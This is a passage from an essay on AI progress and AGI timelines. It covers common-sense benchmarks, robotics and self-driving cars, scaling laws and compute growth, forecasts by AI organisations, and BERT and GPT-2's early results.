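Newer tests are designed around simple questions that the best models still get wrong. Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* describes one with 213 trick questions about space, time and social situations, each with six possible answers. Nine people averaged 83.7% on samples of the questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 17.8%, barely better than guessing, and by November 2025 SimpleBench listed Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 76.4%. In September 2026 Claude Fable 5.1 reached 86.6%, according to Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026). Nine people are too few to set a precise human baseline, but the large gap between people and models in 2024 has closed.

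AI models still make plenty of errors on other tests. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) describes how a user of the social network Mastodon told four AI assistants that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, then asked whether to walk or drive. All four said to walk, although he needed to bring the car with him.

In *BrainBench*, Tang (2026) asked eight models 100 questions of this sort, ten times each. The best, Claude Opus 4.6 with extra reasoning time, got 80.3% right. Questions with a hidden physical requirement were among the hardest, and the models averaged 40% on them. In one, a boat needs repairs at a dock 100 metres along the shore, and the owner asks whether to walk or sail there. Two models of the GPT-4o generation got none of these questions right, while the other six averaged about 53%. Tang did not test people on the questions.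 Every model got the same three questions wrong on all ten attempts, which could mean that those three are faulty.

Models often fail to use knowledge they have. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 nonsensical requests with numbers that invite a calculation, such as a plan to carry water in a slotted spoon. The best of twelve models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap 54.8% of the time. Models that failed could often state the underlying fact when asked about it without the misleading task. Adding a short instruction also prevented many of the errors. Wu and colleagues had selected requests that a strong model got wrong, so these scores don't measure how often such mistakes happen in ordinary use.

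A Google DeepMind test gives a better idea of how reliable the newest models are on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary questions in text and pictures, arranged in groups of four slight variations. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that when a model had to be right consistently across a group, the top five averaged 85.8% and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%. Much of that drop is to be expected, since four independent answers that are each 97% reliable will all be right only 89% of the time. But errors accumulate in the same way when a person relies on a model for a long series of simple judgements.

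Of the remaining errors, 73% involved pictures, and extra reasoning time helped much less with these than with text. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) gives examples that require the kind of intuitive physics and psychology that Lake and his colleagues had in mind. Three leading models described the chains in a photograph of horses pulling a plough as slack, when they were taut and carrying the load. The models described the crew in another photograph as preparing an aircraft for visitors, although its access panels were open. Each model gave the same wrong answer on all three attempts.

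## Robots and self-driving cars

Roboticists had been pointing out since the 1980s that it is hard to give machines the skills people barely notice using, such as telling at a glance whether a chain is taut or an aircraft's panels are open. By 2018, many people saw clumsy robots and delayed self-driving cars as signs that AI had a long way to go.

### Moravec's paradox

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible" to make them perceive and move about as well as a one-year-old. People now call this Moravec's paradox.

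His explanation was that natural selection has had a billion years to refine the parts of the brain that handle sensing and movement, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. People therefore find seeing easy, although it is a complicated task, and algebra hard, although it may be simple for a machine.

Moravec thought robots mainly lacked computing power, and he did not conclude that intelligent machines were far off. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), he compared the best robots of the day to simple invertebrates and expected a thousandfold increase in computing power over the next decade to make reptile-like skills possible. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he recalls estimating the whole brain at 10 trillion operations a second and predicting that a $10,000 computer would reach that speed by about 2020 or 2030.

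Moravec's paradox is also a poor guide to which skills machines will learn first. Vision is one of the oldest skills on his list, yet recognising objects in photographs was among deep learning's first big successes. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan has argued that the paradox mostly describes which problems AI researchers choose to work on, and does not predict which ones will be hard.

A more practical explanation is that data about physical action is slow and expensive to collect. ImageNet's photographs were already on the internet, and OpenAI Five could play 180 years of Dota in a day. A physical robot can practice only in real time, wears out, and needs someone to reset its surroundings. If data is the main reason robots lag, they should improve as it gets cheaper to collect, whereas if evolution is the main reason, they should stay behind however much data researchers collect.

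### Falling robots and learning arms

In June 2015 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the finals of a contest for disaster-response robots. Each robot had an hour to drive a car, get out of it, open a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall, cross or clear rubble, climb stairs and do one surprise task. Human operators guided the robots over a deliberately unreliable connection. Three of the 23 teams completed all eight tasks. The winning team, from the South Korean university KAIST, finished in about 44 minutes with a robot that could kneel and roll on wheels. Many of the other robots fell over, and videos of the falls spread widely.

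The falls showed how far robots were from doing physical work but were weak evidence about deep learning because the teams relied mostly on hand-designed control software and human operators.

Google's grasping experiments were a more direct test. Levine, Pastor and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping*, trained a network to predict, from a camera image and a proposed gripper movement, the chance that the movement would end in a successful grasp. To choose a movement, the robot scored 64 random candidates, kept the best six, drew 64 more similar to those, and repeated the process. It chose again from a new image two to five times a second, so it could correct its aim as it moved.

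Levine and colleagues trained a network to grasp objects using over 800,000 attempts, which between 6 and 14 robot arms made in two months. When emptying a bin of objects that were not in the training data, the network failed on 17.5% of its first 30 grasps, while a hand-designed system with a depth camera failed on 50.8%. The network's failure rate was 47.5% when trained on roughly the first eighth of the data, 36.7% with a quarter and 25% with half. The later attempts were also of better quality, so the amount of data does not explain all of the improvement. Levine and colleagues warned that the network was unlikely to cope with shelves, or with robots that differed much from theirs.

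Two years later, *QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan et al., 2018) used a version of the Q-learning behind DQN. Irpan had published his criticism of deep RL four months earlier. The robot received a reward of 1 if it was holding an object at the end of an attempt and 0 otherwise, minus a small penalty for taking longer. It learned to knock over a ketchup bottle to make the bottle easier to pick up, and to adjust its grip when an object began to slip.

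| | 2016 method | QT-Opt, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp attempts used in training | 900,000 | 608,000 |
| Success on new objects, each returned to the bin | 78% | 96% |
| Success over 30 attempts at emptying a bin | 72% | 76% |

QT-Opt's gain was much smaller when it had to empty a bin, because the last few objects were usually small and often stuck in a corner. Its main dataset took about 800 robot hours, less than the 924 hours that DQN spent on a single Atari game. But collecting it took seven robots four months, with people swapping the objects every four hours during the working day. The robots started with a simple scripted routine that already succeeded 15–30% of the time, and Google ended up with a system that could reliably pick objects from a bin with one kind of arm.

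### Training a robot hand in simulation

Simulation makes practice easier, but no simulator matches the real world exactly. A network trained in simulation learns to rely on the simulator's friction, masses and delays, and may fail on a real robot where these differ slightly.

Domain randomisation deals with this by varying the simulator. OpenAI used it in July 2018 to train a human-like robot hand to turn a block to a requested position. Each simulated attempt had its own values for the block's size and weight, the friction, the strength of the joints, and the noise and delay in the signals. For the version that used cameras, the lighting and colours varied too. Training looked for the network weights θ that do best on average:

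max over θ of the average over ξ of R(θ, ξ)

Here ξ is one set of simulator values and R is the reward the network receives with them. If the range of ξ is wide enough, the real hand is one more variation. The network also had a memory, so it could estimate how slippery or heavy the block was from its first movements, and adjust.

The network practised for about 100 simulated years in 50 hours, then controlled the real hand with no further training. In ten trials it made a median of 13 successful turns in a row before dropping the block or getting stuck, with a range of 1 to the maximum of 50. A network trained without randomisation had a median of 0. Randomisation therefore made transfer possible, but it also required much more practice, since learning the task in a single fixed simulator took only about three simulated years.

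In October 2019, after the cut-off, OpenAI reported that the same hand could solve a Rubik's Cube. Training now automatically widened the range of simulator values whenever the network performed well across the current range. The hand succeeded in 60% of trials when the solution took 15 face turns, but in only 20% for the hardest scrambles, which took 26. An ordinary algorithm chose which faces to turn, and sensors inside the cube tracked their positions, so the network had learned only the finger movements. The project's training runs totaled about 13,000 simulated years.

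By the end of 2018, the block experiment had shown that simulation might replace much of the real practice. It was less clear how far this would go, because a rigid block is fairly easy to simulate, while cloth, food and a cluttered kitchen are much harder.

### Promises about self-driving cars

Most people never saw a robot hand, but they read a great deal about self-driving cars.

| Who | Date | Promise |
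|---|---|---|
| Chris Urmson, Google | March 2015 | to make sure his 11-year-old son would not need a driving licence in four and a half years |
| Ford | August 2016 | cars without a steering wheel in ride services by 2021 |
| John Zimmer, Lyft | September 2016 | most Lyft rides in self-driving cars within five years |
| Elon Musk, Tesla | October 2016 | a drive from Los Angeles to New York with no human control by the end of 2017 |
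| General Motors | November 2017 | driverless taxis in big cities in 2019 |

By the end of 2018, Tesla had not made the drive across the country. Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, had tested some cars near Phoenix with nobody in the driver's seat. When it opened a paid taxi service there on 5 December 2018, it admitted only a few hundred people, and a trained driver sat behind the wheel. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Arizona. According to the preliminary accident report, the software classified her first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle.

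The roboticist Rodney Brooks publicly predicted a much slower rollout than the companies had. The researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues in 2016 typically expected that AI would be able to drive a truck in a little over ten years.

### Why rare situations were hard

Self-driving cars get plenty of data on ordinary driving but little on each kind of unusual situation, because there are so many kinds and each is rare. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of odd event, such as a mattress on the road or a police officer waving traffic through a red light, and each happens once in 10 million miles. A car would meet one every 10,000 miles on average, which is less than a year of driving for a typical American. But a fleet that had driven 10 million miles, as Waymo's had by October 2018, would have met each kind only about once.

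People usually cope with such events the first time because they know what mattresses and police officers are. A network that learns mainly from examples of driving lacks that knowledge. Engineers can write rules for an event or simulate it, but only if they have thought of it.

It is also hard to prove that a self-driving car is safe. American drivers cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a fleet had the same death rate λ per mile, its chance of driving n miles without a death would be about e^(−λn), which falls to 5% when n is about 3/λ. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that a fleet would therefore need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was at least as safe as human drivers. Changing the software makes the earlier miles less relevant to the fleet's current safety.

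### Did the delays imply a long wait for AGI?

Some people lengthened their AGI timelines because of self-driving cars, although mostly after 2018, when more of the deadlines had passed. In the online discussion *Has anyone increased their AGI timelines?*, one commenter had predicted in 2018 that full self-driving would arrive by 2023, and moved their AGI estimate later when that began to look unlikely. The same person expected AI to do much of the work in programming, design and engineering, and to solve the most famous open problems in mathematics, before AGI existed. Someone who counted only intellectual work would have called much of that AGI, so the longer timeline depended heavily on the definition of AGI.

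For definitions of AGI that include physical work, the robotics record was strong evidence against an early date. The 2016 survey's definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), for example, covered plumbing and nursing. In 2018 the best learned systems could empty most of a bin or turn a block, and each skill had taken a large team months of work. Nobody had an easy way to collect data for thousands of other skills.

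The record of robots and self-driving cars is much weaker evidence about AI that does only intellectual work. If Moravec was right that reasoning works only because much older sensorimotor knowledge supports it, a machine that cannot handle objects should also reason badly. But programs had already become superhuman at Go without a body, and in 2018 nobody knew how much of the necessary knowledge a network could get from text.

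Driving also has unusually strict requirements. A car must make the right decision within a second or so, with nobody checking, and a mistake can kill someone. A program that drafts contracts or writes code can be useful with a much higher error rate, because a person can review its work. But AGI, by most definitions, would have to work without constant review, and office work involves rare situations too. Self-driving cars were therefore a fair warning that many years can pass between an impressive demonstration and a system that can work unsupervised.

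How much forecasters should have changed their timelines also depended on what they had expected. Anyone who had believed Musk had good reason to lengthen their timeline by the end of 2018, but the typical survey respondent, who expected self-driving trucks in about 2027, learned very little from a missed deadline in 2017.

### Driverless taxis by late 2026

Waymo opened rides without a safety driver to the general public around Phoenix in October 2020. Several competitors gave up. Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo AI, in 2022. General Motors stopped funding its Cruise taxis in 2024, a year after one dragged a pedestrian along a street in San Francisco.

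Waymo's driverless service grew slowly at first and then fast. In February 2023, Waymo (2023) reported two collisions serious enough to report to the police in its first million miles with no driver. Waymo gave 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 and 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. In September 2026 it gave 1.53 million driverless rides in California alone, or about 357,000 a week, according to Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. That was 50% more than a year earlier. Remote staff still assisted the cars about four times per 100 rides over that quarter.

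By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven over 270 million miles without a driver. Waymo calculates that, compared with human drivers in the same five metropolitan areas, they were in 82% fewer crashes that injured someone and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death. These are the company's own figures, but an earlier analysis with similar results passed peer review. The data are also limited because the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

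Self-driving cars still have trouble with rare situations. Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses even after a software update and a recall of 3,067 vehicles, and the US road safety regulator opened an inquiry on 9 November 2026 (Wilson, 2026, *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*). Two days later, California banned the cars from its freeways because they had repeatedly driven into construction zones. Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere, for the second time that year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). It had offered them in only five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

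Later in November Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles twice on the same day. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, describes one car that drove onto the shoulder to overtake police who were deliberately slowing traffic. The recall documents list eleven incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury. The second recall was for a failure to stay stopped when police signalled by hand, and Waymo had no fix yet.

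A fleet can be much safer than people on average and still fail in situations that most drivers handle without thinking. Waymo partly bypassed the problem of rare situations by choosing where to drive, mapping the roads and keeping staff on call. The sceptics of 2018 were right that the promised dates were far too early and that unusual events would be the hardest part, but these events did not keep driverless cars off the road for decades.

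### Robots pretrained on varied data

Training in simulation worked especially well for walking. In 2020 Joonho Lee and colleagues at ETH Zurich trained a four-legged robot entirely in simulation, and it then crossed mud, snow and loose rubble that the simulator had not included. Robots' ability to handle objects improved more slowly. OpenAI closed its robotics team, and its co-founder Wojciech Zaremba said in 2021 that a lack of data had held the work back, while other fields had plenty.

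Researchers then tried pretraining on whatever data existed, which had worked for language. In 2023 Google DeepMind built RT-2 by taking a model pretrained on images and text from the web and training it further to output robot movements. RT-2 succeeded in 62% of trials with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and surroundings, compared with 32% for its predecessor, which had learned from much the same robot data without the pretraining. Pretraining improved RT-2's knowledge of objects, and it could pick out an object that appeared only in its web data. But its developers reported that it had learned no new movements from the web. Its physical skills still came from demonstrations on robots.

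In April 2025 Physical Intelligence tested a model called π0.5 in homes that were not in its training data, where it put dishes in a sink and made beds. Only about 400 hours of its data came from mobile robots doing household jobs. The rest included data from other kinds of robot, as well as pictures and text from the web. Performance in new homes rose with the number of homes in the training data. With about 100 training homes, the model did nearly as well as one trained in the test homes, though it still made mistakes such as failing to open an unfamiliar drawer.

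Collecting physical data has also become a business. In November 2025 the start-up Generalist AI said it had trained a model on 270,000 hours of recorded manipulation and was adding 10,000 hours a week. The main QT-Opt dataset contained about 800 hours. The company found that the model's errors in predicting the right movement fell steadily as the data grew, much as the failure rate had in Google's first grasping experiment. This supports the view that a shortage of data explains much of the lag in robotics, although a robot with lower prediction error may still fail at an unfamiliar job.

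## Growth in computing power and early measurements of scaling

By the end of 2018, the strongest public evidence against long AGI timelines concerned scaling, or improving a model by using more data, computing power and weights without changing the method much. Researchers had measured how reliably extra data reduced errors, and OpenAI had estimated how fast the largest training runs were growing.

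### Error falls as data grows

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese internet company Baidu tested neural networks on translation, language modelling (by word and by character), image classification and speech recognition. They cut each dataset into subsets, each about twice the size of the last, and searched for the network size and settings that worked best for each subset. The experiments took about 50 years of graphics-chip time.

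On every task the error followed a power law:

ε(m) = α · m^(−β)

Here ε is the error on new examples and m is the amount of training data. The constant α depends on the task and the network, and β determines how fast the error falls as the data grows. Doubling the data multiplies the error by 2^(−β), whatever the starting amount. For translation β was about 0.128, so each doubling cut the error by 8.5%. A system that got 40% of words wrong would get 36.6% wrong with twice the data and 33.5% wrong with four times as much.

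| Task | β | Fall in error when data doubles | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting words | 0.066 | 4.5% | 36,000 times as much |
| Predicting characters | 0.094 | 6.3% | 1,600 times |
| Translation | 0.128 | 8.5% | 225 times |
| Speech recognition | 0.299 | 19% | 10 times |
| Image classification | 0.309 | 19% | 9 times |

The last two columns follow from the exponents. The rows are only roughly comparable because error is the share of wrong answers for images but the average of −ln p for words, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that came next.

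Changing the network's design moved the whole curve up or down but hardly changed its exponent, β. For example, two very different kinds of word-prediction network had almost the same β. Hestness and colleagues found nothing that made β larger, and nobody could explain its values, since existing theory mostly predicted 0.5 or 1.

The power law holds only over a middle range. With fewer than about 25 photographs per category, an ImageNet network did no better than guessing. The curve must also flatten eventually, because more data can't remove every error. Some test labels are wrong, for example, and the start of a sentence doesn't fully determine the next word. None of the real tasks had reached that point. The largest networks did have higher error than the power law predicted, but better training settings closed much of the gap.

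Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues at Google (2017) pointed out in *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* that networks and chips had improved for five years while the largest standard training set had stayed at about a million images. They pretrained a network on 300 million images with automatically generated labels, about 20% of them wrong, and then trained it further on standard datasets. On COCO, a test of finding objects in pictures, the score rose from 34.3 to 37.4. Performance grew with the logarithm of the amount of data, so each tenfold increase added about the same number of points.

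An earlier project had seen performance level off at 100 million images. Sun and colleagues thought this was mainly because its networks were too small. In their own tests, a large network gained 3 points on COCO from the extra data, while a smaller one gained less than 2. An apparent limit of deep learning could therefore be due to the size of the network tested.

But the gains were modest for so much data. Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 77.5% to 79.2%, which removed about 8% of the errors. If Hestness and colleagues' curve had continued, 250 times as many ImageNet photographs would have removed over 80% of the errors. The 300 million images had different categories and worse labels, so the result does not refute the curve, but it suggests that the curve describes the gains from more data of the same kind, which may be hard to get.

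### A 300,000-fold increase in computing power

In May 2018, OpenAI's *AI and compute* reported that the computation used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012. The network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest took about 0.006 petaflop/s-days to train, while AlphaGo Zero, in 2017, took about 1,860. That is about 18 doublings in a little over five years, or one every 3.4 months. The original version of the post, which AI Impacts quoted, gave a doubling time of 3.5 months and, for comparison, a growth of only 12-fold if computation had doubled every 18 months, in line with Moore's law.

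Faster chips explained part of the increase, but more of it came from researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and paying for them. Most large training runs used one to eight graphics chips in 2012–2014 and 10 to 100 in 2014–2016. New techniques and Google's specialised chips then allowed still larger runs.

OpenAI aimed for estimates accurate only to within a factor of two or three, but that error is small next to a 300,000-fold increase. It matters more that important ideas often needed little computation. The 2017 experiments that introduced the transformer, the network design behind later language models, used about a twenty-thousandth as much as AlphaGo Zero. OpenAI also conceded that huge runs sometimes only expose the shortcomings of current algorithms. Still, the largest runs used hardware worth less than $10 million, while the world spent a trillion dollars a year on hardware.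 OpenAI concluded that it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop soon.

### How long could spending keep up?

Two months later Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, worked out when the trend would become unaffordable. The calculation is easiest to follow in factors of ten:

1. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, computation grows by 1.03 factors of ten a year.
2. The price of a unit of computation was falling tenfold every 4 to 12 years, or by 0.08 to 0.25 factors of ten a year. The cost of the largest run was therefore growing by 0.78 to 0.95 factors of ten a year, which is six- to ninefold.
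3. AlphaGo Zero had cost roughly $10 million, and the richest technology companies each spent about $20 billion a year on research and development. That is 2,000 times as much, or 3.3 factors of ten, so a company could follow the trend for 3.5 to 4.2 years.
4. The US government might spend 1% of national income, or $200 billion, as it had at the peak of the Manhattan Project. That is 4.3 factors of ten, which gives 4.5 to 5.5 years.

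Carey's own figures are up to half a year longer because he combined the rates incorrectly, but this does not affect his conclusion. He thought much cheaper specialised chips could add another three or four years. These were upper limits, and the trend could end sooner if AI proved less profitable than investors hoped.

Even a few more years of such growth would provide enough computation to simulate a human brain for eighteen years, by a middling estimate. That estimate is 10¹⁸ operations a second, or about 7 million petaflop/s-days over eighteen years, and on OpenAI's trend the largest run would pass this total after about 3.5 years. But estimates for the brain vary enormously, and those Carey used ranged from less than AlphaGo Zero had already used to tens of billions of times more. The comparison also assumes that a program learns as efficiently as a child, and the Atari results showed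 that deep learning was far from doing so.

Carey also offered a simpler test, based on the gap between the 2012 ImageNet network and AlphaGo Zero, which he put at about six years. Anyone who thought that getting from AlphaGo Zero to AGI would take a bigger advance than getting from that network to AlphaGo Zero should expect to wait more than six years, even if the trend continued.

*Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"* (Garfinkel, revised slightly in February 2019) argued that the same data could even support longer timelines. Someone who assumed that computing power was following Moore's law would have credited the progress since 2012 to fewer than four doublings. It had actually taken eighteen, so each doubling had achieved about a fifth as much as that person thought. And if rapid growth in spending had driven the progress, progress should slow once spending could no longer grow as fast.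 In drug research, people consider it a bad sign when spending rises and output stays the same.

This is a good objection to treating the 300,000-fold increase by itself as evidence of AGI. It is less convincing if some amount of computation is nearly enough for AGI, because faster growth in computation would then bring AGI sooner, whatever the returns have been so far. Garfinkel acknowledged this possibility but doubted that anyone could make a compelling case for a particular threshold.

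### Why lower error did not predict new abilities

The power laws predicted a language model's average error, which can hide large gains in important abilities such as common sense. Suppose a model's average error per word is 4, and one word in a thousand depends on understanding a situation, such as whether the trophy or the suitcase is too big. If the probability the model gives to those words rises from 50% to 100%, its average error falls by only (ln 2)/1000, or about 0.0007. Doubling the training data lowers the average by about 0.18, but all of that improvement might come from learning common phrases, with no gain in common sense.

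In 2018 nobody could tell from a model's error what it would be able to do. Trinh and Le's Winograd results showed that some useful knowledge came with better word prediction, but not how much more would come with further improvement. Hestness and colleagues also took their test examples from the same source as their training data, so their curves could not show whether more data would help in unfamiliar conditions, where classifiers that relied on texture made mistakes.

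A sceptic could accept every measurement and still expect progress to stall. The language models in the Baidu experiments trained on a few hundred million words, and at the measured rate, halving their error would take more than ten trillion words. The best model size also grew with the amount of training data, m, as roughly m^0.69 for one common design. Since training computation is roughly proportional to data times model size, halving the error would take around 50 million times as much computation. The curve might also flatten long before the error halved, and nobody knew whether a model with half the error could do a lawyer's job.

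The weak point in the sceptics' case was that nobody had found where the scaling curves levelled off. Language models also had plentiful data, because they could learn from ordinary text without labels. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, stressed the supply of data when he testified to the US House of Representatives in June 2018 (*Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*). He cited simulations that turn computing power into data and a new OpenAI language model that learned from unlabelled books. He expected computation to keep growing substantially for at least five years. He did not know whether that would be enough for AGI or whether a new breakthrough would be needed, and he thought it "unwise to be too confident in either direction". That was a fair reading of the evidence, because the curves made it hard to claim that deep learning was about to stop improving but did not show how much improvement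 AGI required.

### Who took shorter timelines seriously?

Several organisations argued publicly that AGI might come sooner than most people thought, but they said much less about dates than their reputations might suggest.

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) estimated at least a 10% chance of "transformative AI" within 20 years. He ran the Open Philanthropy Project, a large grant-maker. By transformative AI he meant AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, for example by doing most existing jobs at a similar cost or by replacing scientists in developing a world-changing technology. This is a lower bar than AGI because a system could meet it while lacking many human abilities.

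Karnofsky relied mainly on long discussions with three young AI researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, who had tried to list the important kinds of reasoning that machines could not yet do. It was not clear that the list was long, or that anything on it required decades of trial and error. He thought that deep learning plus one to three more advances of similar importance might be enough. He admitted that the three were his friends and not a representative sample, and that the group might have overlooked many problems. He also thought that some known problems, such as learning without labels, could prove very hard.

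Karnofsky's figure was less unusual than it sounds. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, which began the same month, the median researcher also gave a 10% chance of HLMI within 20 years, and HLMI is a much higher bar. Anna, the imaginary forecaster with a median of 2058, gave the same figure. Karnofsky differed from most researchers mainly in thinking that a 10% chance called for action. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he said Open Philanthropy was placing a larger "bet" on this cause that year than on its other priorities.

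In April 2017, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, reported in *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) that its researchers gave a "moderately higher probability" to AGI before 2035 than they had a year or two earlier. They had not reached a consensus, and on average they still thought there was a medium-to-high chance that AGI would not exist by then. Their reasons for the change included more money and talent in the field, and AlphaGo having beaten top players without a major new idea. The *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quotes MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky saying that it was hard to guess how many insights AGI still needed, and that the next breakthrough would not make guessing easier.

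In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and wrote that the timeline "remains uncertain". It promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that came close to AGI first, typically when the rival had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. This was a condition for acting, not a forecast, and TNW (2018) reported that OpenAI had no current timeline for AGI.

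In June 2018, Brockman told VentureBeat that nobody knew whether the simple ideas behind deep learning would go further or break down, and that the field was "in a bit of a fog". That November, OpenAI's research director, Ilya Sutskever, said in a conference talk that OpenAI had reviewed six years of progress and concluded that "near term AGI should be taken as a serious possibility" (Synced, 2018).

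OpenAI had an interest in making this argument because it was recruiting, and its post on computing power ended with an invitation to apply for a job. But it had also published its evidence, so outsiders could assess the argument without having to trust it.

None of these documents gave a median date for AGI. They did not really dispute that AGI was probably decades away, and their arguments were compatible with the typical survey respondent's estimate of 40 years, but they disputed the confidence that it would not come much sooner. A careful reader in 2018 could find informed people who rejected a near-term probability of zero or 1%, but not a detailed public case for expecting AGI by 2030.

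Some people have recalled private conversations from around 2018 in which others took much shorter timelines seriously. These memories may be accurate, but someone who expected AGI soon has more reason to mention it now than someone who expected it in 2100. Outside observers also could not have used these conversations as evidence at the time.

### What happened to the trends

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, March 2019) is the best-known statement of the case for scaling. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, wrote that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that make use of computation had beaten methods that rely on human knowledge "by a large margin". He argued that researchers kept building in their own knowledge because it helped in the short term, but simpler methods overtook theirs as computers became cheaper.

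An observer in 2018 could not have read Sutton's essay, but its main examples, such as chess and Go, were already familiar. Its argument depends on falling prices, whereas OpenAI's trend depended on rising budgets, so Carey's arithmetic does not affect it. But falling prices alone would have increased computing power only tenfold every 4 to 12 years, and Sutton gave no date for AGI.

GPT-2, released in February 2019, improved steadily with model size. That September, *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) extended the earlier work on data by predicting error from data and model size together.

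Carey was right that the growth in computation could not continue at that pace, and it slowed even before money ran out. *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, from 2021, estimated that the computation used in the largest known training runs had less than doubled since OpenAI's post. In January 2022 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that one of the largest models of 2020 had used 600,000 times as much computation as the 2012 network, only about twice OpenAI's figure for 2017. CSET expected high costs and a shortage of chips to slow growth further.

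Over the longer run, growth was slower but still very fast. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the computation used to train leading language models had grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Better algorithms added to the effect. The supply of text also lasted longer than a sceptic might have guessed. DeepSeek trained its base model on 14.8 trillion word fragments, more than the ten trillion words that had looked remote on the Baidu curve.

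## BERT and GPT-2

The scaling curves of 2017 showed how fast a language model's errors fell with more data, but not which abilities the model gained as its errors fell. BERT and GPT-2 soon gave some early evidence about those abilities. Google published BERT in October 2018, in time for the 2018 observer to read about it. OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019, about six weeks after the cut-off.

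### One kind of network, two training tasks

Both models are transformers, a kind of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer splits text into words or fragments of words and represents each one as a list of numbers. In every layer, it updates each word's list using the lists of other words:

new list for word i = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ · vⱼ

Here vⱼ is a version of word j's list, and aᵢⱼ is the share that word i takes from it. The network calculates new shares for each text by comparing the words' lists, and the shares each word takes add up to 1. Researchers call this attention. In "She left the milk out overnight, so it went sour", a trained network might give "milk" a large share when updating "it".

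BERT learned by filling in blanks. If "milk" is hidden in "She left the milk out overnight, so it went sour", BERT uses the words on both sides of the gap, especially "sour", to give a probability to every word that could fill it. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) picked 15% of the word fragments at random for BERT to predict. They blanked out most of these but left a tenth unchanged and replaced another tenth with random words, because the texts BERT would work on later contained no blanks. BERT also learned to judge whether one passage followed another in the source text. It trained on 2.5 billion words of Wikipedia and 800 million words from books.

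GPT-2 learned by predicting the next word from the words before it. After "She left the", the word "milk" is hard to predict, since she could have left the house or the party. After "She left the milk out overnight, so it went", the word "sour" is fairly easy. The probability of a whole text is the product of these predictions:

P(text) = P(w₁) · P(w₂ | w₁) · P(w₃ | w₁, w₂) · …

Training adjusts the network to make this product as large as possible for real text. A model trained this way can also generate text by repeatedly choosing a likely next word and adding it to the end.

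In both tasks the right answer is already in the text, so nobody has to label anything.

### BERT's scores in October 2018

Devlin and colleagues then fine-tuned BERT separately for each test. They added a small output layer and trained the whole network on that test's labelled examples, which took at most an hour on one of Google's cloud machines. They compared BERT with the best earlier systems, including GPT, the OpenAI model from June 2018 that had learned from unlabelled books.

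| Test | Best earlier result | BERT | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE, a collection of language tests | 72.8 | 80.5 | not given |
| SQuAD, questions about a paragraph (F1) | 91.7 | 93.2 | 91.2 |
| SQuAD 2.0, where some questions have no answer (F1) | 78.0 | 83.1 | 89.5 |
| SWAG, a test of common sense | 78.0% | 86.3% | 88% |

GLUE's tasks include deciding whether a film review is favourable, whether a sentence is grammatical and whether two questions mean the same thing. Programs had passed the human score on the original SQuAD before BERT. BERT's best result on that test combined seven models.

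The SWAG score was the most surprising. Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) had published the test in *SWAG* only two months earlier. Each question gives a video caption and the start of the next one, and the program picks the most plausible of four endings. In one question, a woman on a stage sits down at a piano. In the right ending, she nervously puts her fingers on the keys, and in a wrong one, her sister is playing with a doll.

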